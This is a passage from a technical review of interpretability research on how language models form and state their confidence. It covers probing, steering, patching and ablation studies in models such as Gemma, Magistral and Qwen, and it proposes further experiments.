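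| Model | Difference in similarity | Pairs with opposite decisions | Correlation of confidence with following the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.132 | 12 | −0.227 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.057 | 10 | −0.213 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | −0.031 | 13 | −0.230 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.036 | 10 | −0.218 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.061 | 3 | −0.156 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.047 | 6 | −0.223 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.030 | 10 | −0.022 |
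| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking | +0.026 | 7 | +0.012 |

Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed reliably with its decision. With so few pairs for each model, the other differences could easily be due to chance. Confidence weakly tracked the decision in every model except Claude.

Jeripity Venkata attributes Claude's near-zero correlations to its often following the document with high confidence when told to rely on its own knowledge. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's correlation was −0.587 for obscure subjects with only the two versions described above, and that set includes the prompts to rely on its own knowledge. The overall figure also includes famous subjects and a third prompt, which told the models to answer only from the document. With that prompt, nearly every answer followed the document, and the rating meant confidence in the document. Adding those cases would weaken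 the relationship in any model, and GPT-4o's correlation also falls, from −0.726 to −0.227. Claude's confidence therefore seems to have tracked its decisions fairly well where the rating had a clear meaning.

Even the strong correlations don't show what produced the confidence. The models rated their confidence after the reasoning had probably reached a conclusion, so the rating may just reflect which conclusion they reached. The study also compared traces that happened to be similar, written in response to different prompts, rather than holding the argument fixed. Pasting one finished trace into both versions of the prompt would show how much the framing alone changes the rating.

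A model can also be highly confident in incompatible answers with no argument for either. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, attribute this to *suggestibility*, a readiness to accept a claim because it appears in the prompt. In a hypothetical example from their ICLR 2026 slides, a model says it is 90% confident that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 90% confident that he was born in 1990. They also tested the idea on 1,000 trivia questions.

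For each question, Qwen3-8B produced ten candidate answers and judged each one separately. The researchers measured its confidence in each answer as the probability of "Yes" against "No", not as a written percentage, then added up the ten results, giving less weight to answers that overlapped. The total should be close to 1 if the model can answer the question, and close to 0 if it can't and its confidence reflects that. The total would also be close to 1 if the model were confident in a single wrong answer. The average total was higher on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right, so the model was more inclined to accept several incompatible answers on the questions it got wrong.

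If the model gave 90% to every claim out of habit, its total confidence would be the same on questions it got right and questions it got wrong. The total was higher on questions it got wrong, which suggests that the presence of a claim partly explains the high confidence when the model has little knowledge to weigh against it.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct for suggestibility by dividing the confidence in an answer by the total:

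corrected confidence = f(c₀) / max(1, Σ f(c))

Here f(c₀) is the confidence in the model's answer, and the sum covers that answer and the alternatives. In the birth-year example, each answer drops from 90% to 50%. Combining this correction with agreement between repeated samples lowered ECE by 0.08 to 0.09 on average compared with the best existing method on two sets of factual questions.

They also point out that high confidence in both claims may not be strictly irrational, since each prompt contains different information. If people usually ask about true claims, being asked about 1980 is slight evidence for 1980. Still, a reader who sees only one reply can't know that the model would have been just as confident in the other claim.

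### The minimum controls

Any experiment that changes a model's reasons also changes wording, length and layout, so it needs versions that change only the wording, length or layout while keeping the reasons fixed. The table uses a short argument: the museum is free on Sundays, today is Sunday, so entry is free today.

| Control | Example | What a change in confidence would suggest |
|---|---|---|
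| Paraphrase | "Nobody pays on a Sunday, which is what today is, so entry is free" | Sensitivity to wording |
| Reordering | Say that today is Sunday before giving the museum's rule | Sensitivity to the position of a premise |
| Irrelevant context | Put a page of a play before the question | Sensitivity to surroundings |
| Matched neutral sentence | Add "Now for the next part of the question" where the test version has "I have checked this rule" | A reaction to any added text |

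Someone has to check that each paraphrase and reordering preserves the argument. If a paraphrase raises confidence by 10 points on half the questions and lowers it by 10 on the other half, the average change is zero even though the wording matters. The experimenter should therefore also report the average size of the change, ignoring its direction. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that confidence is stable, since a small experiment can miss a large effect. The experimenter should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, say 3 points, and check that the confidence interval excludes anything larger.

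These controls are most useful when compared with a version of the argument that has a real flaw, such as a rule that applies on Saturdays. If the flaw lowers the model's stated confidence by 20 points and a harmless paraphrase changes it by 1, that confidence depends on the argument, at least on that question.

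## Trace where the network forms the confidence it states

Editing the text can show that stated confidence depends on the reasons, but not how the network produces that effect. Suppose an error planted in the reasons lowers a model's stated confidence from 90 to 70. The network may have computed its confidence from the argument when it wrote the number, or it may have computed it as soon as the answer was complete and retrieved it later. If the planted error doesn't change the number, the edit doesn't show what the number does depend on. With access to a model's activations, researchers can look for the point where confidence forms and alter it there.

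### What the methods can and can't prove

*Probes* like those Kale trained to predict correctness can also predict stated confidence from the activations at one layer and token. Because stated confidence is a number, researchers usually report R², the share of its variance that the probe accounts for on new data. A high R² shows that the activations contain information related to confidence, but not that the network uses it. If hard questions tend to be long, a probe might predict confidence from activations that only record length.

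*Steering* tests for influence. Researchers average the activations from high-confidence cases, subtract the average from low-confidence cases, and add the difference to the activation h in a new case:

h′ = h + α · (mean of h at high confidence − mean of h at low confidence)

Here α sets the strength of the added direction. If the model then states higher confidence, activations at that point can influence the number. But the direction also includes everything else that differs between the two groups, such as topic familiarity, and a large α can have effects that never occur in normal use.

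In *patching*, researchers corrupt part of the input so that the output changes, then put back the original activation at a single place. They measure how much of the original output returns:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

High recovery means this activation contains enough information to produce the output. It doesn't mean the model normally relies on it, because the same information may exist elsewhere. *Mean ablation* tests for reliance by replacing an activation with its average over many questions, which removes the information specific to the current question. If the output changes, the model was probably relying on that activation, but if it doesn't, the model may have used a copy of the information elsewhere.

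An *activation swap* puts an activation from one question (the donor) into the model's run on another (the recipient). If low-confidence donors lower the recipient's confidence rating and high-confidence donors don't, the activation carries something that affects the rating. That could be confidence itself or something correlated with it, such as familiarity.

*Attention blocking* stops the computation at one token from using the activations at another. If the output changes, the connection mattered. An unchanged output is only weak evidence that the model didn't use the information at the blocked token, because that information may have travelled through a third token or moved in an earlier layer.

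### Computed on request, or stored with the answer

Kumaran and colleagues used all six methods to test whether the network computes its confidence only when asked for it (the *just-in-time* hypothesis) or computes it along with the answer and stores it for later (the *cached retrieval* hypothesis).

The main model was Gemma 3 27B, which answered trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break (the post-answer token), and then a request to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. The final prompt token was a colon, after which Gemma wrote its rating.

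Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the request for a confidence rating can't affect how the network processes the post-answer token. If the network computes confidence only when the rating is requested, the post-answer token may hold facts about the answer but shouldn't hold an assessment of it. If the network stores confidence there beforehand, interfering with that token should change the rating, and should do so at earlier layers than interfering with the final token. As a control, the researchers also interfered with the token right after the post-answer token.

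| Method | Post-answer token | Final prompt token | Control token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Works best at layers 21–25 | Works best at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Patching | 24.3% recovery at layer 25 | Nearly full recovery in late layers | No recovery |
| Mean ablation | Partial disruption, most at layer 25 | Partial disruption after layer 30 | No effect |
| Swap | Rating moves towards the donor's, most at layer 26 | The same, at later layers | No effect |

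The order of the layers matches what cached retrieval predicts. The nearly full recovery at the final token is not very informative, because the network calculates its rating directly from that activation. The 24.3% recovery at the post-answer token is more informative but modest. If the original rating was 95% and corrupting the answer lowered it to 5%, patching would bring it back to about 27%. Some shortfall is expected, because the researchers restored one token at one layer and left the answer corrupted everywhere else.

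The steering direction came from the 25 answers with the highest ratings and the 25 with the lowest. All were correct, so it can't simply be a direction for correctness. Another possibility is that the post-answer token holds the content of the answer and not an assessment of it. To test this with swaps, Kumaran and colleagues matched donors and recipients for length and compared each cross-confidence swap with a swap between two questions of similar confidence. Both kinds of swap bring in foreign content, but only the cross-confidence swaps systematically moved the rating towards the donor's. A donor's activation might still carry familiarity with the topic, which would also tend to go with high confidence.

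### The route to the stated number

To find out how the rating gets from the post-answer token to the final token, the researchers blocked attention between them, twelve layers at a time. They used a minimal prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, with few tokens between the answer and the rating. Blocking this connection changed about 21% of ratings, with the largest effect around layers 30–36, while blocking attention to a control token changed about 10%. The connection therefore matters, but most ratings stayed the same when it was blocked.

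Blocking the final token's access to the question and answer also changed only about 10% of ratings. Kumaran and colleagues take this to rule out just-in-time computation, which seems too strong. In the full prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens describing the ten ratings, blocking the final token from the post-answer token had no effect. They explain this by saying that the information can travel through the tokens in between. But if it can, those tokens could also gather information about the answer and evaluate it after the request has appeared, and blocking only the final token's access wouldn't prevent that.

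Another experiment by Kumaran and colleagues addresses this better. When they blocked every later token in the full prompt from attending to the answer, about 70% of ratings changed. When they let only the post-answer token attend to it, 40% changed. The post-answer token can therefore pass on much of what the rating needs, but apparently not all of it. This is good evidence that Gemma stores an assessment and uses it, but weaker evidence that little else contributes. Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant route rather than the only one.

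### What the network stores

The stored assessment could just be a record of how probable the answer's tokens were. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with six measures of answer probability, including the average over the answer's tokens, the lowest value and the value for the first token. Together the six explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. They then calculated how much the post-answer activations added:

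R² added = R² of activations and probabilities together − R² of probabilities alone

At layer 40 the activations added 38 percentage points, so they store much more than token probability. Kumaran and colleagues think the extra information is an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. That is possible, but the 38 points would also include the effect of anything else in the activations that predicts the rating, such as the type of question. Layer 40 also comes after the layers where blocking the connection had the most effect, so the network may never use some of what the probe found there.

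The probes also predicted confidence from the control token, even though interfering with that token had no effect. A researcher using only the probes could easily have concluded that the control token helps produce the rating.

Steering, patching and ablation at the token just before the answer had no effect on the stated confidence, although they should have if the signal that selects the answer also determined the confidence. Probes found only a weak signal at that token, with an R² of about 0.2, compared with 0.75 at the token after the answer. The signal is stronger in multiple-choice questions, where the model sees the possible answers before choosing. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an R² of 0.39 just before the answer in the same model, and almost nothing at the end of the question, before the options appear. So the model seems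 to need at least a candidate answer before it can assess its confidence, which counts against a common source that is complete before the model has any candidate answer.

A later study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the assessment stored at the post-answer token helps the model detect its own errors. The researchers showed Gemma its own answer and asked whether it was correct. A probe on the post-answer token predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a combination of stated confidence, answer probability and actual correctness. When the researchers corrupted the answer, patching this token restored some of the model's ability to detect errors. Because the assessment can count against an answer the model has just given, it fits a second-order account better than a first-order one.

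The other study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), asked models whether to show their answer to a user or say "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the post-answer token predicted this later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROC for the decision was 0.68. The stored signal may therefore be closer to a readiness to stand by the answer than to an estimate of how likely it is to be correct.

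### Could the interventions be misleading?

Any intervention might put the network into a state that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common across a wide range of methods. Kumaran and colleagues checked for it by measuring the cosine similarity between the altered and original activations. They report that all the shifts stayed within the natural variation between questions. Their figures mostly support this, but the stronger steering gave similarities of 0.992 to 0.994, below the natural range of 0.998 to 1. The measure is also insensitive, because if activations from unrelated questions already have a similarity of 0.998, a change that greatly affects the rating could lower the similarity only slightly.

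A closer match wouldn't settle the matter either. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on the test prompts, but an intervention could activate them and produce the expected output by a route the model doesn't normally use. They then tried to detect these false successes by measuring how far each altered activation was from natural ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing.

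In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, Liu and Chen found signs of this in at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found signs of it in about 30% of the successes on one grammar task, but they used a method that searches for whatever change produces the desired output. Kumaran and colleagues did no such search, and they found the same token, at similar layers, using several kinds of intervention. A hidden pathway is unlikely to explain all of that, though the similarity check does little to rule it out.

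### When the model reasons first

Gemma wrote no reasons in these experiments, so its stored assessment could only have come from the question and the answer. Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether the finding extends to models that reason, using Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral AI. Magistral answered trivia questions with a reasoning trace. They then showed it the question, the trace and the answer, and asked for a confidence rating without further reasoning.

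Probes at points along the trace found more and more information about the eventual rating. The amount peaked at the last token of the trace, where it was about the same as at the post-answer token. When the researchers corrupted the question, trace and answer, patching the post-answer token restored much of the model's confidence. Swaps at that token also worked, mainly when a low-confidence case received an activation from a high-confidence one. (Kumaran and colleagues think this imbalance may reflect Magistral's strong tendency towards high ratings, since it rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain".)

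However, ablating the post-answer token alone had no more effect than ablating the control token, whereas the same ablation had disrupted the ratings in Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model has copies of the information throughout the trace, especially near its end, and that the final prompt token can use those copies directly. This would explain why the post-answer token is sufficient to restore confidence but not necessary for it. Ablating the end of the trace and the post-answer token together would test this explanation.

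The Magistral result doesn't establish that stated confidence comes from the reasons, because the activation at a word in the trace can also contain anything the network computed from the question, including an early assessment that it carries along as it writes. The control probe found almost nothing, but it used the activation at the third token of the question, before the network had processed the rest. A probe at the question's last token would be a better comparison.

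Kale's probes showed that information about correctness also builds up as a model answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) studied reasoning models on factual questions and found that a probe at the boundary between trace and answer was much better calibrated than the confidence number the model then wrote. The network therefore has useful information by the end of the trace that the model doesn't fully express.

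### Why storage doesn't mean separate pathways

Cached retrieval can sound like evidence that the reasons are irrelevant. If the network has already stored its confidence by the time it reaches the request, the argument on the page may seem to be decoration. This doesn't follow, because the network may have used the argument to compute what it stored. Consider two possible structures for a model that reasons before it answers:

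question → reasons → stored assessment → stated confidence

question → stored assessment → stated confidence, with the reasons as a by-product

Steering, patching or swapping the stored assessment would change the stated confidence in both structures, because these experiments intervene after the point where the structures differ. Suppose a trace for 17 × 24 contains the mistake 17 × 4 = 58. The post-answer token comes later, so the network can store a low assessment there in response to the mistake. When asked for its confidence, the network can retrieve that assessment without attending to the argument again. The stated confidence would then depend on the reasons even though the network stored the assessment in advance.

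Patching in Magistral can't separate the two structures either, because the researchers corrupted the question and the whole response at once. The experiment shows that the post-answer activation holds enough information to restore confidence, but not which part of the text that information came from.

A model's internal state of confidence can also influence its reasons. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. Wherever a reasoning trace proposed an answer, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and calculated the expected rating. They defined a confidence direction as the difference between the average activations at high and low ratings.

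Steering along this direction changed the rating, as expected, but also what the model did next in the trace. In Qwen 3 32B, steering towards low confidence raised the probability of a word like "Wait" or "But" after a proposed answer by 42 percentage points, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 22. When the researchers kept steering from a proposed answer in the middle of the trace onward, steering towards high confidence shortened the rest of the trace by about 1,300 tokens on average, and steering towards low confidence lengthened it by about 2,500.

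A state of low confidence might therefore cause a model both to write a hesitant trace and to give a low number later, as the common source hypothesis predicts. But an earlier step in the trace, such as a failed check, may have produced that state. Because reasons and confidence could influence each other repeatedly as the trace unfolds, an experimenter has to specify exactly which text or activation to change, and when.

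Steering shows that such an influence is possible but doesn't measure how strong it normally is. Without steering, the correlation between the rating and whether the model stopped at that proposal was only 0.15. A direction that Cheng and colleagues built from the difference between stopping and continuing changed the probability of backtracking but had little effect on the rating. Rating a proposal and deciding whether to stop there evidently share some internal structure but are not the same.

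### The components that write a high number

The experiments on Gemma locate confidence at particular tokens, while Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that turn it into a high number. Each layer of a language model contains several *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an *MLP block*, which processes the result at each token separately. A *circuit* is a set of these components and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour.

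They studied two models with about 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen and Llama families, which answered a factual question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. They took questions the model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the correct one, and measured the change in its preference for high ratings over low ones. To find the circuit, they used the cases where this preference fell sharply. They gave each connection in the network a score, roughly

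score = (activity with the model's answer − activity with the correct answer) × effect on the preference

About 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect in most settings. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. In Qwen, nearly all of the most important components were MLP blocks in the last third of the network.

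Steering the top ten components away from overconfidence lowered ECE on one set of factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. This confirms that the circuit affects the stated number, but not that the number became more informative. Llama's Brier score after the change was 0.161. A model that was right 20% of the time and rated every answer at 20% would have similar scores, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, but its ratings would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

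The circuit might have been responding to the correct answer's length or wording. To check this, Zhao and colleagues repeated the search in Qwen with the four kinds of substitute described earlier.

| Substitute for the model's wrong answer | Change in preference for high ratings | Top-ten components shared with the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | −8.50 | 10 |
| Correct answer in other words | −8.24 | 9 |
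| Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | −8.68 | 7 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit produces confidence in whatever the model has said, largely regardless of whether it is true. The figures support this, but they don't show that the confidence is baseless. All four substitutes replaced the model's own preferred answer. If Qwen wrongly believes that Henry Feilden was an architect, "politician" and "board game" both conflict with that belief, so a sincere but mistaken assessment would give lower confidence in both cases.

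The circuit isn't good evidence for a habit of writing high numbers, either. A component that raised every rating by the same amount would be equally active with either answer, so the difference in the formula would be zero and the search would miss it. Zhao and colleagues also compared the circuit with the one that retrieves the answer, and found that the two shared only about three of their top ten components. Some difference is inevitable, since one circuit produces a number and the other a name. Because the models gave no reasons, we can learn from the experiment about the last stage of writing the number, but not whether an argument could influence it.

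### When words of doubt and numbers come apart

A model can also express doubt in words without lowering its numerical confidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested this in Qwen3-4B with short logic stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. When asked if the pencil is in the blue box, the model should say it might be. If the story also rules out the red box, the model should say it is.

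The model was asked to complete a sentence, to answer with the option of saying "I don't know", or to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. When the story left the answer open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of sentence completions, 27% of cases where it could have said "I don't know", and 80% of ratings.

To find the cause, Mazzaccara and colleagues used *transcoders*, separately trained models that imitate MLP blocks and split their activity into many *features*, only a few of which are active at once. They identified the 20 features that contributed most to expressions of uncertainty such as "might" and "could". Suppressing these features lowered the share of correctly uncertain sentences from 99% to 0%, but suppressing the top 20 certainty features had no effect on certain sentences. They infer that certainty is the model's default, supported by many shared features, and that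 a small set of uncertainty features has to override it.

Boosting the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences. It also led the model to say "I don't know" in 30 of 82 cases where it had wrongly committed to an answer. But it corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings.

Mazzaccara and colleagues attribute this last result to saturation, because the model gave the rating "5" an average probability of 0.95 in those cases, but that is probably only part of the explanation. In the sentences, boosting raised the average probability of an uncertain word from 0.11 to 0.95, or from odds of about 1 to 8 to odds of 19 to 1. A change in odds of roughly the same size, away from "5", would have lowered its probability from 0.95 to about 0.11. This calculation is rough because it uses averages, but the features seem to have much less influence on digits than on words. That isn't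 very surprising, since the researchers selected the features for their effect on words.

If reasoning traces work in the same way, the features that make a model fill its reasons with "might" and "perhaps" could hardly affect its stated confidence. We don't know whether traces do work this way, because the experiment used one small model with its reasoning switched off. The rating prompt was also ambiguous. The model had to rate its confidence in "the answer to the yes/no question" without first giving an answer, so a "5" might sometimes have meant that the model was certain the story didn't settle the question.

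### The missing experiment

None of these studies edits a finished trace and then follows the effect through the stored assessment to the stated number. The closest experiment used a tiny two-layer model. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) replaced the text of a rationale but patched in the activations from the original, then tested which version determined the claim that the model produced next. With patching after the first layer, 73% to 89% of outputs followed the original activations in models trained to keep rationale and claim consistent, compared with 31% in a model without that training. The output was a claim, not a confidence rating, but the same design would work for confidence.

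The experimenter would start with problems that a reasoning model can't solve without working through them step by step, and write two traces of equal length for each, one sound and one flawed, that end in the same answer. Edited reasons had only a weak effect on confidence in the models that Yang and colleagues tested, so it would make sense to look first for a model whose stated confidence clearly falls when the trace is flawed, since otherwise there would be no effect to locate in the network.

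Next, the experimenter would use a probe to check whether the stored assessment at the post-answer token also falls. Finally, they would exchange the post-answer activations between the two versions and leave the text alone. The numbers here are invented:

| Trace in the text | Source of the post-answer activation | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound trace | 88 |
| Flawed | Flawed trace | 60 |
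| Flawed | Sound trace | 81 |
| Sound | Flawed trace | 67 |

The flaw lowers confidence by 28 points. Restoring the activation from the sound argument recovers 21 of those points, even though the flawed argument is still in the text. On these numbers, about three-quarters of the reasons' effect passes through the stored assessment.

The exchange must cover every layer at the post-answer token. If it covered only layer 25, later layers could attend to the trace again and undo the change. In a model like Magistral, the last row of the table might also stay close to 88, because the final prompt token could use the sound trace directly. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test while blocking all tokens after the post-answer token from attending to the trace. Using activations from a harmlessly paraphrased trace would control for the effects of the exchange itself.

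| Stored assessment after the flaw | Stated confidence after the flaw | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls, and mostly returns with the sound activation | The reasons affect the number through the stored assessment |
| Falls | Falls, and doesn't return with the sound activation | The reasons affect the number by another route |
| Falls | Stays the same | The network registers the flaw, but something such as habit determines the number |
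| Stays the same | Falls | The network uses the trace directly when it writes the number |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The number doesn't depend on the flawed step, or the model didn't notice the flaw |

A second intervention would test for a common source. The experimenter would steer the model towards low confidence at the end of the question, before any reasoning, but insert the trace and answer from the unsteered run, so that the text was identical in both runs. If the model's stated confidence still fell, an early internal state would have affected it without changing the written reasons.

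## Test whether doubt, correctness and stated confidence share one internal signal

A reasoning model might write "Wait, let me check that", get the answer wrong, and then say it is 60% confident. On the common source hypothesis, one internal signal produces both the doubt and the number, so a hesitant trace would usually come with low confidence. If separate signals produce them, a model could express many doubts in its trace and still write "95%". The same question arises for correctness, because a network can contain information about whether an answer is right that doesn't affect the number. Researchers test this by extracting a direction in the activations for each quantity and checking whether the directions coincide, or whether steering along one changes the other quantities.

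### What the angle between two directions measures

A probe's direction is the list of weights it gives to the numbers in an activation. A *difference of means* is the kind of direction described earlier for steering, the average activation in one group of cases minus the average in another. For two directions u and v, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

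A cosine near zero is weak evidence that two quantities are unrelated. In a model whose activations have 2,048 numbers, two directions chosen at random typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so a badly estimated direction will look nearly perpendicular to almost anything. Suppose the true directions have a cosine of 0.5, but each estimate has a cosine of only 0.3 with its true direction. If the errors are independent, the estimates will have a cosine of about 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.045.

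Quantities with perpendicular directions can also rise and fall together. On a chart of people's heights and weights, the axes are perpendicular, but taller people still tend to weigh more.

Later layers can connect the directions too. Let u be a direction for confidence and v a direction for backtracking, perpendicular and each of length 1. A later layer might measure how far the activation h extends along u and add some multiple k of that amount along v:

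h′ = h + k · (h · u) · v

If an experimenter adds α units of the confidence direction u before this layer, the result contains an extra kα units of the backtracking direction v. Adding v before the layer has no effect along u. Confidence would then influence backtracking, but not the reverse. The cosine between u and v is zero in both cases, so only steering can reveal this kind of influence.

### Directions for accuracy and stated confidence

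Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times, then trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the activation at the end of the prompt. In a separate prompt, they told the model not to solve the problem and asked it to rate its chance of solving it from 0 to 100. They trained a second probe to predict that rating.

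In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probes reached an R² of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence, but the cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

Noise in the probes could explain such a small cosine, so a second test is more convincing. Miao and Ungar found ten directions for accuracy and ten for confidence, then tested the probes with each set deleted from the activations. Without the confidence directions, a probe for accuracy kept 72% to 96% of its R², depending on the layer. Without the accuracy directions, a probe for confidence kept 96% to 99%. Deleting the directions for the same quantity the probe measured reduced its R² to about zero. So the network holds most of the information about accuracy and confidence separately, but there is some overlap, since the best-matched combinations of the two sets had a correlation of up to 0.40.

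This separation is partly a consequence of the model's inaccurate ratings. If a model gives similar ratings to questions it usually solves and questions it usually fails, a direction that predicts the ratings can't also predict accuracy well. Miao and Ungar go further and attribute the miscalibration to a failure to read out information the model has. The probe results fit that explanation, but the probes were trained on the model's known success rates, and the model may have no comparable way to extract the same information.

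Steering along a confidence direction did change the model's stated confidence. On maths problems, Mistral's average confidence rating was 65% without steering, 23% with the strongest downward steering and 99% with the strongest upward steering. The steering vectors were large, up to three-quarters of the length of a typical activation.

For each question, Miao and Ungar then steered the model's rating towards the accuracy probe's estimate. ECE on maths fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. But the corrected rating can't depend on the reasons a user would read in the model's answer, because the probe uses an activation from before the answer starts, and the model gives its rating in a separate run in which it doesn't solve the problem.

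### What "reasoning contamination" refers to

Miao and Ungar also compared difference-of-means directions for accuracy and confidence under two prompts. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the cosine between the two directions rose to 0.26 at layer 21. When the prompt also asked the model to solve the problem, the cosine was negative throughout and reached −0.63 at layer 15. They call this the *reasoning contamination effect* and conclude that reasoning disrupts the signal for stated confidence.

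Their procedure doesn't support that name. They took the activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. In the joint prompt, shown in the appendix, they also ask for the rating before the solution. If the model follows that order, reasoning it hasn't written can't affect its rating. Only the request differed between the conditions, so the result is at most an effect of expecting to solve the problem.

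Even that isn't certain, because the two prompts end differently. The rating prompt ends with "Confidence:", so the network is about to produce a number, while the joint prompt ends with instructions for formatting the answer. The activation at the last token is therefore used for something different in each case, which could change both directions.

A negative cosine could also arise if the questions with high ratings happened to be mostly hard ones, because the confidence direction would then include difficulty and point away from accuracy. In that case, stated confidence under the joint prompt should have an AUROC below 0.5, which an experimenter can check without looking at any activations.

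To test for contamination by reasoning, an experimenter would put the same request for confidence after a finished reasoning trace, after unrelated text of the same length, and directly after the question. Podolak and Verma varied the length of reasoning and found that stated confidence became more informative as the model reasoned longer, which gives some reason to expect the opposite of contamination.

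When Miao and Ungar steered the model's confidence while it was solving the problem, larger changes in confidence came with larger losses of accuracy. The confidence direction evidently isn't independent of the computation that solves problems. But a large push in a random direction might reduce accuracy similarly, so steering in random directions would be a useful control.

### Steering confidence and steering backtracking

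In their study of backtracking, Cheng and colleagues tested influence both ways. Besides their confidence direction, they used the difference between stopping at a proposed answer and continuing, which they call the *commitment direction*. They steered all three models along each direction at a single token, with pushes as large as a typical activation. The table gives the difference between the effects of pushing up and pushing down.

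| Model | Backtracking probability: commitment direction | Backtracking probability: confidence direction | Rating from 0 to 9: commitment direction | Rating from 0 to 9: confidence direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 55.6 points | 58.5 points | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.1 points | 64.5 points | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| R1 Qwen 32B | 81.4 points | 74.4 points | 0.6 | 6.1 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment direction, which was built for that purpose, but the commitment direction had much less effect on the rating. The confidence direction strongly affected backtracking even though the two directions were nearly perpendicular. Near the layers where the confidence direction worked best, the cosine between them averaged 0.028 and never exceeded 0.122.

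The rating scale limits the measured effect of upward pushes along the confidence direction, because a model that already rates its answer 8 can rise by only one point. Pushing up along the commitment direction raised ratings 31% to 59% as much as pushing up along the confidence direction, while pushing down lowered them only 6% to 19% as much. In the third of cases with the lowest initial ratings, which had more room to rise, the confidence direction added 2.5 points in Olmo and Qwen and 1.9 in R1 Qwen. The commitment direction added 0.9 points in Olmo, 1.2 in Qwen and 0.4 in R1 Qwen. So the commitment direction has a weak influence on stated confidence, though in Qwen it isn't negligible.

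The commitment direction seems to act close to the point where the model chooses its next word. When Cheng and colleagues mapped each direction to the tokens it promotes or suppresses, the commitment direction mapped mostly to words like "However" and "But". In Olmo, the confidence direction had words like "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. A third direction, which separated high from low probability of backtracking, changed that probability more than either of the others but had little effect on the rating.

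They also checked whether the confidence direction only reflected position, since later proposals tend to get higher ratings. Matching the high and low groups for position removed 83% of the position difference between them, and the direction kept 89% of its effect on backtracking.

In Olmo and Qwen, the activations also predicted more accurately than the written rating whether the model would stop at an answer it had proposed. Cheng and colleagues measured how far each activation extended along the confidence direction when the model proposed an answer. This measure's correlation with stopping was 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for the rating. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the rating barely correlated with stopping (0.09 and −0.03), but the internal measure still did (0.36 and 0.58). In R1 Qwen, the internal measure did not correlate with stopping.

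Cheng and colleagues also compared steering with changing the text. When the model was about to reconsider a proposed answer, they replaced the proposal with a sentence expressing confidence in the same answer. The probability of a backtracking word rose by about one point in Olmo and Qwen and fell by six in R1 Qwen. Steering at the last token of the original sentence lowered that probability by 48 to 71 points. Adding a confident sentence after the original was more effective at making the model finish soon afterwards, but a neutral sentence produced much of the same effect. Confident wording and internal confidence can therefore have very different effects on what a model does next.

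### Editing a description of an activation

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, changed a model's tendency to express doubt by editing descriptions of its activations. Vitenko used a *natural language autoencoder*, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other reconstructs the activation from the description. The last paragraph of each description predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced this paragraph with a prediction of either doubt or an ordinary next step, reconstructed one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference between the two activations to the network at a paragraph break.

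The table shows how often Qwen3-1.7B opened its next paragraph with an expression of doubt, on problems it had answered correctly.

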